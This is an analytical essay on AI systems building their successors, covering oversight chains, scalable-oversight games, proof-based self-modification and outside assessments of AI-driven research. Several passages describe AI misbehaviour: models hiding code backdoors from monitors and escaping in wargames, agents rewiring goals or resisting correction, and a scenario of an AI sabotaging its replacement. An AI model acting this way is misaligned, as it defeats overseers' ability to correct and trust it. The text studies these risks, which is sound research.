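*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano's general answer to the worry that small errors will accumulate. An agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would normally pass the distortion on to its successors, perhaps in a worse form. But a corrigible agent, one that helps its overseer to correct it, prefers to build successors that share the overseer's real preferences, even if it doesn't know them perfectly. Its successors should then drift back towards those preferences, as a ball rolls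 towards the bottom of a basin.

A simple model helps to show what this requires. Let *e*<sub>*n*</sub> be the share of judgements that generation *n* gets wrong. Each round adds new errors *d* and removes a share *c* of the old ones:

*e*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = (1 − *c*) *e*<sub>*n*</sub> + *d*.

If each round adds 2 percentage points to the error rate and nobody removes any errors, a system that began with no errors gets 20 per cent of its judgements wrong after ten rounds. If each round also removes half of the existing errors, the error rate never goes above *d*/*c*, or 4 per cent. If each round removes only a tenth, the limit is 20 per cent, but the error rate approaches it more slowly than in the first case.

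So a small *d* is not enough, and much depends on *c*. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a critique from December 2025, describes the basin as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which engineers test a design, then find, understand and fix its problems. On that description, *c* reflects how well engineers understand the system. *c* could fall as systems become harder to understand, and would fall further if an error made a system worse at noticing errors.

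### Aligning a slightly stronger system each time

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 post, makes the generation-by-generation argument without relying on imitation. It responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post argues that each generation of AI only has to build a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, and that successor does the same, so no system ever has to align a vastly smarter one.

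The post starts with agents that follow instructions on machine learning research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. Developers ask these agents to build a system that follows instructions on 24-month tasks. They then ask that system to build one they can trust in other fields, such as leadership and diplomacy. For this to work, building a trustworthy 24-month agent has to be a 12-month task.

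The post suggests that many 12-month agents could together score the work of one 24-month agent, even if that work is beyond any one of them. The weaker agents could also test their successor on questions for which they have an answer key. For example, they could ask it to forecast past events whose outcomes it doesn't know. This second method seems sound for forecasts, but it is less clear what the answer key would be for a question such as whether the successor would sabotage its own replacement.

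The argument also relies on oversight growing with capability. As AI systems do more work, people find that work harder to evaluate, but the systems can also do more to evaluate it. If developers ran 10,000 copies of a trustworthy AI researcher at ten times human speed, they would get 100,000 researcher-years of work every year, and much of it could go into checking.

Some readers objected that the post starts by assuming alignment is solved. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, and asked how anyone would check whether a change to an AI system improved it or helped it evade oversight. The author replied that by then a slightly weaker AI system would do the checking, rather than people. Whether to trust that system depends on the one before it, and so on back to the first, which the author thought would not need to be much smarter than people. Like Christiano's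 claim about year *N* and year *N* + 1, the argument starts from a system that people already control.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any such starting point exists. According to the post, they argue that a human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem and that people could not trust an AI clever enough to solve it. The post suggests in response that thousands of one-year research agents working together might be enough, but acknowledges that such agents might scheme against their developers by default.

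The author's reply to readers also weakens the inductive version. The company's staff begin by judging the assistant themselves. Five generations later, the fourth successor judges the fifth, and the staff accept the verdict because they trust the chain of judgments that led to it. Each system may have an overseer that can judge it, as the argument requires, while the staff can no longer judge any of them. If any judgment in the chain was wrong, the staff may not be able to tell.

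### How small the chance of failure has to be

Smaller steps may be safer, but there are more of them. Let *f*<sub>*k*</sub> be the chance that generation *k* goes wrong if all the earlier ones went right. The chance that none of the first *N* generations goes wrong is

(1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *f*<sub>*N*</sub>).

| Chance of failure in each generation | No failure in 10 | No failure in 100 | No failure ever |
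|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 60% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1% every time | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 5%, then halving each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% divided by the generation's number | 86% | 77% | 0% |

If the chance of failure is the same in every generation, however small, a failure will eventually happen. A system may avoid failure forever if the chance falls fast enough for the sum of all the chances to be finite. For example, if the chance starts at 5 per cent and halves with each generation, the sum is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 per cent, so the chance of never failing settles near 90 per cent. Dividing 5 per cent by the generation's number also makes the chance keep falling, but the sum grows without limit, so a failure still happens eventually.

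That difference matters less if there are few generations. In the last row of the table, the chance of an unbroken record stays at or above half for more than 500,000 generations. If only ten generations matter, their failure chances only need to have a small sum. Christiano expects tens of important improvements at most, so he can accept a weaker condition than someone who wants a guarantee for all time.

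Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express a constant risk as a "control half-life", the time after which the chance of having kept control falls to half. If each succession has a failure chance *p* and they come at intervals of τ, the half-life is

τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − *p*).

If each new generation has a 5 per cent chance of failure and one is released every three months, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50 per cent after about 3.4 years. With a 1 per cent chance per generation, it takes about 17 years. Releasing generations half as often would double both times, unless each step then became larger and riskier.

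A company would probably estimate the risk for a typical generation and use the same number every time, which treats the generations as independent. But the 5 per cent might instead reflect doubt about whether the method is sound. If an unsound method fails straight away and a sound one never fails, the chance of getting through ten generations is 95 per cent, not 60. Dependence can also raise the risk, if a slight fault in one generation makes it a worse judge of the next. The total chance of failure cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so if that sum is small, the total risk is small whether or not the generations are independent.

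Repairing failures also helps. If somebody catches and reverses four out of five failures before they do harm, a 5 per cent chance of failure in each generation effectively becomes 1 per cent, and the chance of getting through ten generations without a harmful failure rises from 60 to 90 per cent. However, a generation that has gone wrong can't be relied on to report it, and it may be the judge of the next one. The repair therefore has to come from people, an older version that the company has kept, or a held-out check.

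Nobody has shown that the chance of failure falls from one generation to the next, though better tools and more checking should reduce it. Computer security gives reason for some caution, because programmers have been fixing holes for decades while new features keep introducing new ones.

### Measuring oversight in games

Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes with capability by having language models play four games. In each game, one side, the Guard, is the overseer, and the other, Houdini, tries to get past it.

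- In Mafia, villagers talk among themselves and vote to find the secret killer in the group.
- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two debaters who defend opposite answers and picks the winner.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program that still passes its tests, and another looks for it.
- In Wargames, an AI in a role-played story tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

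They gave each model separate Elo ratings as Guard and as Houdini. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the chance that a Guard rated *E*<sub>G</sub> beats a Houdini rated *E*<sub>H</sub> is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>),

so a player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' preferences. They then estimated how often a chain of overseers could control a system 400 general points above the first overseer, with the gap divided into the best number of steps.

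| Game | What happens as general ability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the 51.7 per cent success rate in debate is hardly better than no oversight, even though it is much higher than the rates in the other games. In three of the four games, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, which is the trend that the generation-by-generation argument depends on. The success rates were still low, and Engels and colleagues find that they generally fall further as the gap widens.

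Their model also helps to show when small steps are worth taking. Suppose that both sides' skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and that the overseer has a head start of *a* points against an equally capable opponent. If developers cross a general gap of *G* points in *n* equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

[1 + 10<sup>(*G*/*n* − *a*)/400</sup>]<sup>−*n*</sup>.

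Small steps help only if the overseer starts with an advantage. Otherwise, they give the other side more chances to win. With no head start and a gap of 400, covering the gap in one step succeeds 9.1 per cent of the time, and covering it in two succeeds only 5.8 per cent of the time. With a head start of 600 and a gap of 1,000, one step succeeds 9.1 per cent of the time, but six steps succeed 62 per cent of the time. The post's argument that each generation need only align a slightly stronger one depends on such an advantage.

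These numbers are not forecasts for real systems. The researchers prompted the models to be deceptive, measured single steps of oversight and multiplied the results. The models date from early 2025 or before. The more capable ones scored higher because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked, not because they were better at hiding a working one from the Guard. The backdoors were also simple and often obvious to people, whereas a real one might be spread across several files.

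The method may be more useful to the company than the numbers. Before each release, it could have the successor hide faults in code and see how many its reviewers find with help from the present assistant. Suppose they found 80 per cent of the present assistant's hidden faults but find only 60 per cent of the successor's. In Elo terms, their lead has shrunk from about 240 points to 70, and after another drop of the same size they would find 36 per cent. The company would learn that its reviewers might not be able to judge the next generation's work while they could still judge most of the successor's.

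### Learning from a weaker teacher

An overseer may also have to train a system more capable than itself. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2023)* tested this by training stronger models on the judgements of weaker ones, as a stand-in for people training superhuman AI. A strong model can outperform its teacher. If the teacher's mistakes are random, the student tends to ignore them and learn the pattern behind the correct answers, but it may learn a consistent mistake as part of that pattern.

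*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student model's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.22. This result is useful to an overseer because disagreement can be measured without knowing the right answers. But the overseer usually can't check the assumptions, and a successor could also disagree because it has become worse.

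The same work finds that the weak teacher and the training objective are what mainly limit the student's results. The teacher has to do well on new examples and be well calibrated (when it is 80 per cent sure, it is right about 80 per cent of the time). Developers also have to stop training early enough, or the student starts to copy the teacher's errors. Similarly, quality rose and then fell when Gao and colleagues optimised too hard against a learned score.

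In a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired the more capable Opus 4.8, which is encouraging. But people had already chosen the audit that measured the faults, and they may not be able to choose one for a system far more capable than they are.

### When the checkers share a blind spot

The 2025 post expects additional checking to keep pace with gains in capability. This works only if the additional checkers catch faults that the others miss. Suppose each checker misses 10 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, three checkers together miss one fault in 1,000. But if 5 per cent of faults lie in a blind spot that all checkers share, three checkers together miss about 5 per cent, and adding more cannot bring the figure below 5 per cent.

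*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives some reason to expect shared blind spots. It measures how much more often models make similar mistakes than their accuracy alone would predict, and finds that more capable models make more similar ones. This holds in both datasets studied and within their individual categories, and question difficulty explains little of it. The trend is stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Using a different architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes more varied.

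The study looked at mistakes in answering questions, which may not match failures to notice a sabotaged patch, and it predates the current generation of models. If the pattern carries over, though, it is a serious problem for the arithmetic above. The chance of failure could fall for a few generations as the company adds checkers, then level off at the rate at which all the checkers miss the same problem. If that rate is above zero, the chances of failure added up over all future generations have no finite sum. To lower the rate further, the company would need checkers that fail in different ways, such as people, ordinary software tests or models trained on different data, and it would have to measure whether their failures do differ.

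### Using better oversight to build stronger systems

Even oversight methods that work can leave a company worse off. In 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes, agreed on priorities for AI safety research. They recommended more work on scalable oversight but warned that it has uses beyond safety and may add to the risk if developers use it to build systems too capable for people to monitor reliably. They also pointed out that AI companies increasingly rely on AI overseers in their own research, although nobody has verified that these overseers are aligned.

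Suppose that copies of the current assistant let the company's staff review 50,000-line patches as reliably as they used to review short ones. The company could use this help to find more of the current assistant's faults, which would lower the risk. It could also use the help to justify releasing a successor whose work nobody could review without it. If the copies shared a blind spot with the successor, the staff would have no other way to find the faults the copies missed.

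## What a system can prove about its successor

Even if a successor passed 3,000 tests without a failure, the coding-assistant company could not rule out one failure in every 1,000 tasks. A chain of overseers leaves similar doubts. A proof would be stronger evidence because it covers every case its assumptions allow, including those nobody thought to test. If each system could prove that its successor was safe and would hold the next system to the same standard, the inductive version of the inference would be true.

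### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it proves that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and its utility function, a formula for how well it is doing, such as the total reward it can expect. The searcher then tries out possible rewrites together with possible proofs. It makes a rewrite once it has proved a theorem of this form for some time *t*:

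*u*(make the rewrite at time *t*) > *u*(keep searching at time *t*).

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite has higher utility than continuing to search, including the utility of any better rewrites it may find later. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its utility function and provided that its axioms are consistent. The utility of a rewrite also depends on everything that happens afterwards, including further rewrites, so one proof should cover all the generations that follow.

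Nobody has built a practical version of the machine. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass up some useful rewrites. This does not worry Schmidhuber, who points out that people can't do much either when no proof exists. He also thinks some cases are easy, such as a rewrite that would double the speed of part of the proof searcher, because the gain over the machine's lifetime would far outweigh the moment it takes to install.

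The time the search could take is a more serious problem. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones a larger share. He shows that the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the right program would need alone. But if there are *K* possible instructions and the right program is *l* instructions long, that constant is about *K*<sup>*l*</sup>. With 16 possible instructions and a program only 30 instructions long, it is about 10<sup>36</sup>. A computer that took a billion billion steps a second would need about 40 billion years to take 10<sup>36</sup> steps. The machine could switch to a faster searcher, but the slow one would first have to find a proof that justifies the switch.

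The coding-assistant company would get stuck before the search began, because it would need a formula for good code and axioms about what its customers will ask for. It would also need a proof, short enough to write down, that a particular set of billions of weights behaves well. These difficulties help explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with tests.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

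Unlimited computing power would not solve everything. The company wants a successor that will find solutions the present assistant can't. The present assistant therefore can't work out in advance everything its successor will do, and has to judge it on more general grounds. Similarly, a chess player who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still be sure the grandmaster will win. AI safety researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of depicting minds smarter than his own.

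In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem using imaginary agents that act only on proofs. Suppose agent *A* takes an action only if its proof system *T*, which includes ordinary arithmetic, proves the action is safe. *A* is considering whether to build *B*, a faster agent with the same proof system and rule. It seems that *A* should be able to approve *B*, since they have the same standards.

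Write □*S* for "*T* proves *S*". *A* would reason like this:

1. *B* takes an action *b* only if □(*b* is safe).
2. If □(*b* is safe), then *b* is safe.
3. So whatever *B* does is safe.

*A* can read the first line from *B*'s design. The second line states that *T* is sound, meaning that what it proves is true. *A* needs *T* to prove this for every action *B* might take. Adding this seems harmless, since anyone who relies on *T* presumably believes it is sound.

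Letting *T* prove its own soundness is harmful because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if *T* proves "if □*S*, then *S*", then *T* proves *S*. In other words, *T* can prove that its own proofs of *S* are reliable only if it can prove *S* anyway. If *T* proved its own soundness for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. It would also prove that every possible action is safe, including deleting all the customers' databases, so *A* would approve *B* and anything else.

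The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *L* that means "If *T* proves this sentence, then *S*." Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in arithmetic. Assume that *T* proves "if □*S*, then *S*".

1. If *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves what *L* says, which is "if □*L*, then *S*".
2. If *T* proves *L*, then *T* also proves □*L*, because checking a proof is a routine calculation.
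3. From these two steps, if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *S*.
4. By the assumption, if *T* proves *S*, then *S*. So if *T* proves *L*, then *S*.
5. That is exactly what *L* says, so this reasoning has proved *L*.
6. *T* can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so *T* proves *L*. By step 3, it also proves *S*.

The argument holds whatever *S* is. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the resulting difficulty for *A* the Löbian obstacle. It prevents *A* from approving *B* by this route even if *B* is perfectly safe.

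A Gödel machine could face the same obstacle. To prove that a better proof searcher would raise its utility, the machine may have to prove that any rewrite the new searcher proves useful really is useful. Even Schmidhuber's easy example may depend on this, since finding proofs sooner helps only if the proofs are sound. His theorem about optimal rewrites holds for any rewrite the machine proves useful, but the machine may not be able to prove much about the rewrites that matter most.

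### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is for each generation to use a weaker proof system than the last. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic. *T*<sub>1</sub> adds axioms stating that *T*<sub>0</sub> is sound, *T*<sub>2</sub> adds the same for *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses *T*<sub>10</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>9</sub>, because it does not have to prove that its own system is sound. After ten successions, the latest agent uses *T*<sub>0</sub> and can approve no more successors. If Christiano is right that only tens of improvements matter, designers could start at *T*<sub>100</sub>. But they have to choose the number in advance, and each successor can prove less from its axioms than its predecessor could, even though it was meant to be more capable.

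Designs that let every generation trust an equally strong successor can fail in another way. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. If the agent can prove that its successor will press the button, it has no reason to press it now. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. A system that knew its own probabilities exactly would contradict itself over the sentence *G*, "The system gives this sentence a probability below one half." If it gave *G* a probability below one half, *G* would be true, and the system would be certain of *G*. If it gave *G* a probability of one half or more, *G* would be false, and the system would be certain that it was false. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that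 the contradiction disappears if the system knows its own probabilities only to within some margin, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. The system then gives *G* a probability of exactly one half, and remains unsure whether its own probability is slightly lower than that. This approach gives up exact self-knowledge, and no program can calculate all of these probabilities.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method that a computer could in principle run to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as it calculates. The probabilities work like prices in a market where no trader with a computable strategy of limited complexity can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A program using this method comes to trust its own future probabilities, much as people might accept whatever they would believe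 after another year of study. But the guarantees apply only in the long run, and the program may make many mistakes first. It is also far too slow to use, so a company could not rely on it to decide about a release next month.

So a system can have well-founded confidence in its successor if it does not require certainty, much as people trust colleagues without being certain of them. But this leaves a small chance of failure in each generation, and those chances add up.

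### When an idealised agent keeps its goals

A successor that reasons perfectly could still pursue different goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an ideal agent would choose to change its own goals. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

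| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Version it expects to choose its later actions | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The ones it will have then | Present or modified | Replaces its goals with trivial ones |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | Present | Is indifferent, so may change itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present ones | Modified | Makes only harmless changes |

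Suppose the agent values each future step at 0.9 times the one before, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. If it expects to earn 0.5 per step by playing well, its total is 5. The hedonistic agent uses the bug because 10 is more than 5. The realistic agent estimates how many games its modified self would win. A version that no longer cares about winning might earn only 0.1 per step when judged by the agent's current goals, for a total of 1. That is less than 5, so the realistic agent leaves its goals unchanged.

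Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for a realistic agent behaves this way on the path the agent actually follows. Hibbard's similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, so it would be of limited use to a developer whose agent had followed a different optimal policy.

The theorem does not cover some ways of cheating. The chess agent would not change its utility function, but it might still change the chess program to report wins that never happened. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do.

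A realistic agent's tendency to preserve its goals can also be a problem for its overseers. If developers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn better goals over time, it will want to turn itself into an agent that stops learning. An agent could therefore preserve its goals perfectly through a thousand improvements and still be as dangerous as at the start, or more dangerous because it is more capable.

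### When self-improvement destroys the ability to learn

An agent might also change itself in ways that leave it unable to learn reliably from the evidence it has. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the utility–learning tension. A change can raise an agent's utility on the evidence it has while weakening the conditions that let it generalise to new cases.

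Their results depend on capacity, which they usually measure by the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For example, an agent might sort points on a line into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. Polynomials of degree up to *d* have a capacity of *d* + 1. With degree 99, the agent can match any labels on 100 points, even random ones, so a perfect score on only 100 examples is no evidence that it has learned anything.

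Suppose the agent raises the degree of its polynomials whenever doing so increases its utility. Wang and colleagues prove that it keeps its guarantee of learning from enough data, whatever their source, if and only if all the rules it could reach by modifying itself, taken together, have a finite capacity. A finite capacity for each version is not enough. Every polynomial has a finite degree, but polynomials of all degrees together have unlimited capacity.

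They propose two gates that every change has to pass:

- The error on a separate validation set has to fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error and τ is a margin the designer chooses.
- The new version has to stay within a family of rules whose capacity is at most *K*, which the designer fixes before seeing the validation data.

The 2ε is needed because the measured errors of the old and new versions could each be off by ε, in opposite directions. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 20 per cent and can fall no lower than 5 per cent, a τ of 1 percentage point allows at most 15 changes. The agent can use the same validation set every time without selecting candidates that were merely lucky, because ε already allows for every rule in the family.

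This protection needs a lot of data. Ignoring constant factors, ε is about √(*K*/*n*) for *n* validation examples. If *K* is 100 and *n* is 10,000, ε is 10 percentage points. Every change would then have to reduce the measured error by 21 points, which is impossible when the error is 20 per cent. With a million examples, the required reduction falls to 3 points. A large neural network may well have a capacity *K* of a billion or more, and an ε of 1 point would then take about 10 trillion examples.

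The gates also have to stay in place. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent could have reason to weaken them, since they block changes that would raise its utility. Designers would have to make the gates unchangeable, enforce them from outside, or require any change to a gate to pass its own gate. Lenat took the first approach when he added code to Eurisko that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

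The proof that an agent will actually go on increasing its capacity without limit relies on the assumption that the agent gets extra utility for capacity itself, a bonus designers would not normally include. An agent that fails the capacity condition loses a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but it may still be able to learn in practice. Large neural networks, for example, can often memorise random labels and yet do well on new examples of real tasks.

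*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) applies the idea to oversight, arguing that an overseer who checks only present behaviour may miss that a system is becoming harder to correct. Suppose a correction once reduced a fault by 10 percentage points, and the system then made five changes to itself, each halving the effect of human feedback. The same correction would now reduce the fault by about 0.3 points. The system could seem to behave as well as before until somebody tried to correct it. The evidence is a theoretical argument and a small artificial experiment, so nobody knows how often this happens. But the company could test whether a standard correction still works as well on each new version.

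### Where trained networks do not fit the theorems

Schmidhuber assumes that an agent has a utility function it can consult, as do Everitt and colleagues. Developers write an objective for training a neural network, but the network may learn to pursue something else. Salib gives the example of an AI trained to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. They had rewarded it for opening chests, but it had apparently learned to value keys as well. A proof that its successors would keep the training objective would not have covered the goal the AI had actually learned.

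The assumption that an agent knows what its modifications will do also fails for retraining. Betley and colleagues did not expect narrow training on insecure code to produce a model whose answers called for enslaving people. Wang and colleagues assume that all data come from one fixed source, which is not true when a successor takes on new kinds of work. Present systems do not rely on proofs to accept their successors, so Löb's theorem does not stop them from approving a successor, but these theorems also give them no good reason to do so.

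Proof may be more useful for the ordinary software around a model. Engineers could try to prove that the model can't write outside its test environment, whatever it tries, or that it can't edit the program that accepts new versions. Such proofs don't depend on predicting how a neural network will behave. But they hold only as long as that software stays the same, and Pu and colleagues warn that changes to the improvement process may invalidate earlier verification.

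### Whether an AI would fear its successor

Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason not to. The gap between what training rewards and what an AI learns is also central to his argument. He uses words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

Suppose training rewarded an AI for making paper clips, but the AI learned to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting instead. The successor is an improvement by the training objective, but it would use metal that the first AI wants to bend. The first AI can copy its training objective exactly, but not its values, which are scattered across billions of weights that it cannot read. It therefore faces much the same alignment problem as people do.

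What the AI does next depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to recognise this risk, to improve itself, and to align a successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six possible orders. In the three that he rates as most dangerous at first sight, the AI can align a successor before it recognises any risk, so it never has a reason to stop. He thinks these are unlikely because recognising the risk seems necessary for solving it, and also for deliberate self-improvement. They would be likely only if alignment tended to happen by accident or as a by-product of other work, in which case he suggests capable AI might come to share human values anyway. He expects AI systems to recognise the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later solve alignment. If so, and if the AI systems got to decide, progress would level off at around human ability until somebody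 solved alignment.

Salib's argument has gaps even if he is right about the order. It applies only to AI that considers its own goals before it improves itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves its agents without that step, and Salib regards narrow systems of that kind as a serious danger. An AI could also recognise the risk in general but wrongly believe it had solved the problem. People make mistakes like that, and Stroganov's study suggests AI models can too.

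An AI may also recognise that its successor could be misaligned and still choose to create it. Suppose that, by the AI's own standards, its present prospects are worth 1, an aligned successor would be worth 10, and a misaligned one would be worth nothing. Creating the successor is then a good bet if the chance of alignment is above 10 per cent. If the company plans to replace the AI soon, so that its present prospects are worth only 0.2, the chance needs to be above just 2 per cent. A comment on Salib's shorter version of the argument makes a similar point about competition and the threat of shutdown.

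Other readers suggested that an AI could choose safer improvements, such as faster hardware, better models of the world, or temporary copies that it deletes after a task. It could also change itself in small steps and keep backups. Salib agrees that some improvements carry less risk, but expects them to bring smaller gains. He also argues that a successor with different goals would not want to restore the backup. This is a good objection only if the successor controls the backup, rather than the original AI or a person.

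Even if Salib is entirely right, the overseer gets only a delay, which ends once the AI can align a successor with itself. Salib also suggests that AI systems might try to stop people from building better ones by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results. The company's coding assistant would then have a motive to sabotage its replacement, and the company might be relying on that assistant to help build the replacement.

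## Letting AI do the improvement work under human review

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, usually with people choosing the goals and reviewing the results. Whether review keeps this work safe depends on how much there is to check and whether the reviewers can recognise mistakes.

### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out. By that index, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and Stroganov's study gives some reason to distrust models as judges of their own progress. But overrating Claude equally in both months could not by itself have produced such a steep rise.

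According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. In engineering, people still have to give it a goal, but they no longer have to tell it how to reach that goal. It is much worse at judging which goals to pursue.

An outsider with an ordinary account can get some sense of how well AI does this work. In a single prompt with no real detail, Conitzer asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and tested several. The resulting model was poor, as he expected given how little computing power he had. He takes this as evidence that AI can carry out many of the steps in building a model, but not that it can come up with radically new ideas.

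Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the harder part in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers they produced. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. The study covers only two cases, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. But they were also unusually well placed to spot a weak answer. A company's reviewers will seldom know a question that well before they review an AI system's work on it.

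### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside check on a company's claims is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took 11 weeks, from August to October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

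Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
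| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later progress look faster. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

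METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It may therefore not carry over to less tidy work.

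METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas.

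In nearly all of this work, AI is helping people. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) has his full statement. METR also saw signs that AI working alone would soon play a larger role.

Progress can be fast while risk remains low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, although METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

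### What the critics dispute

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the assessment that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up, which would worsen the risks. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe where a redaction mattered.

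Readers can see how the estimate of 1.9 varies with the method. They have much less information for judging the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause.

Some critics also doubt that AI is the right explanation. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes his newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, reports objections from sceptics including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. They complained of a lack of empirical rigour, or observed that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing faster than its models' capabilities. All three work for Anthropic's competitors, though Holtz and Krier were also giving personal views.

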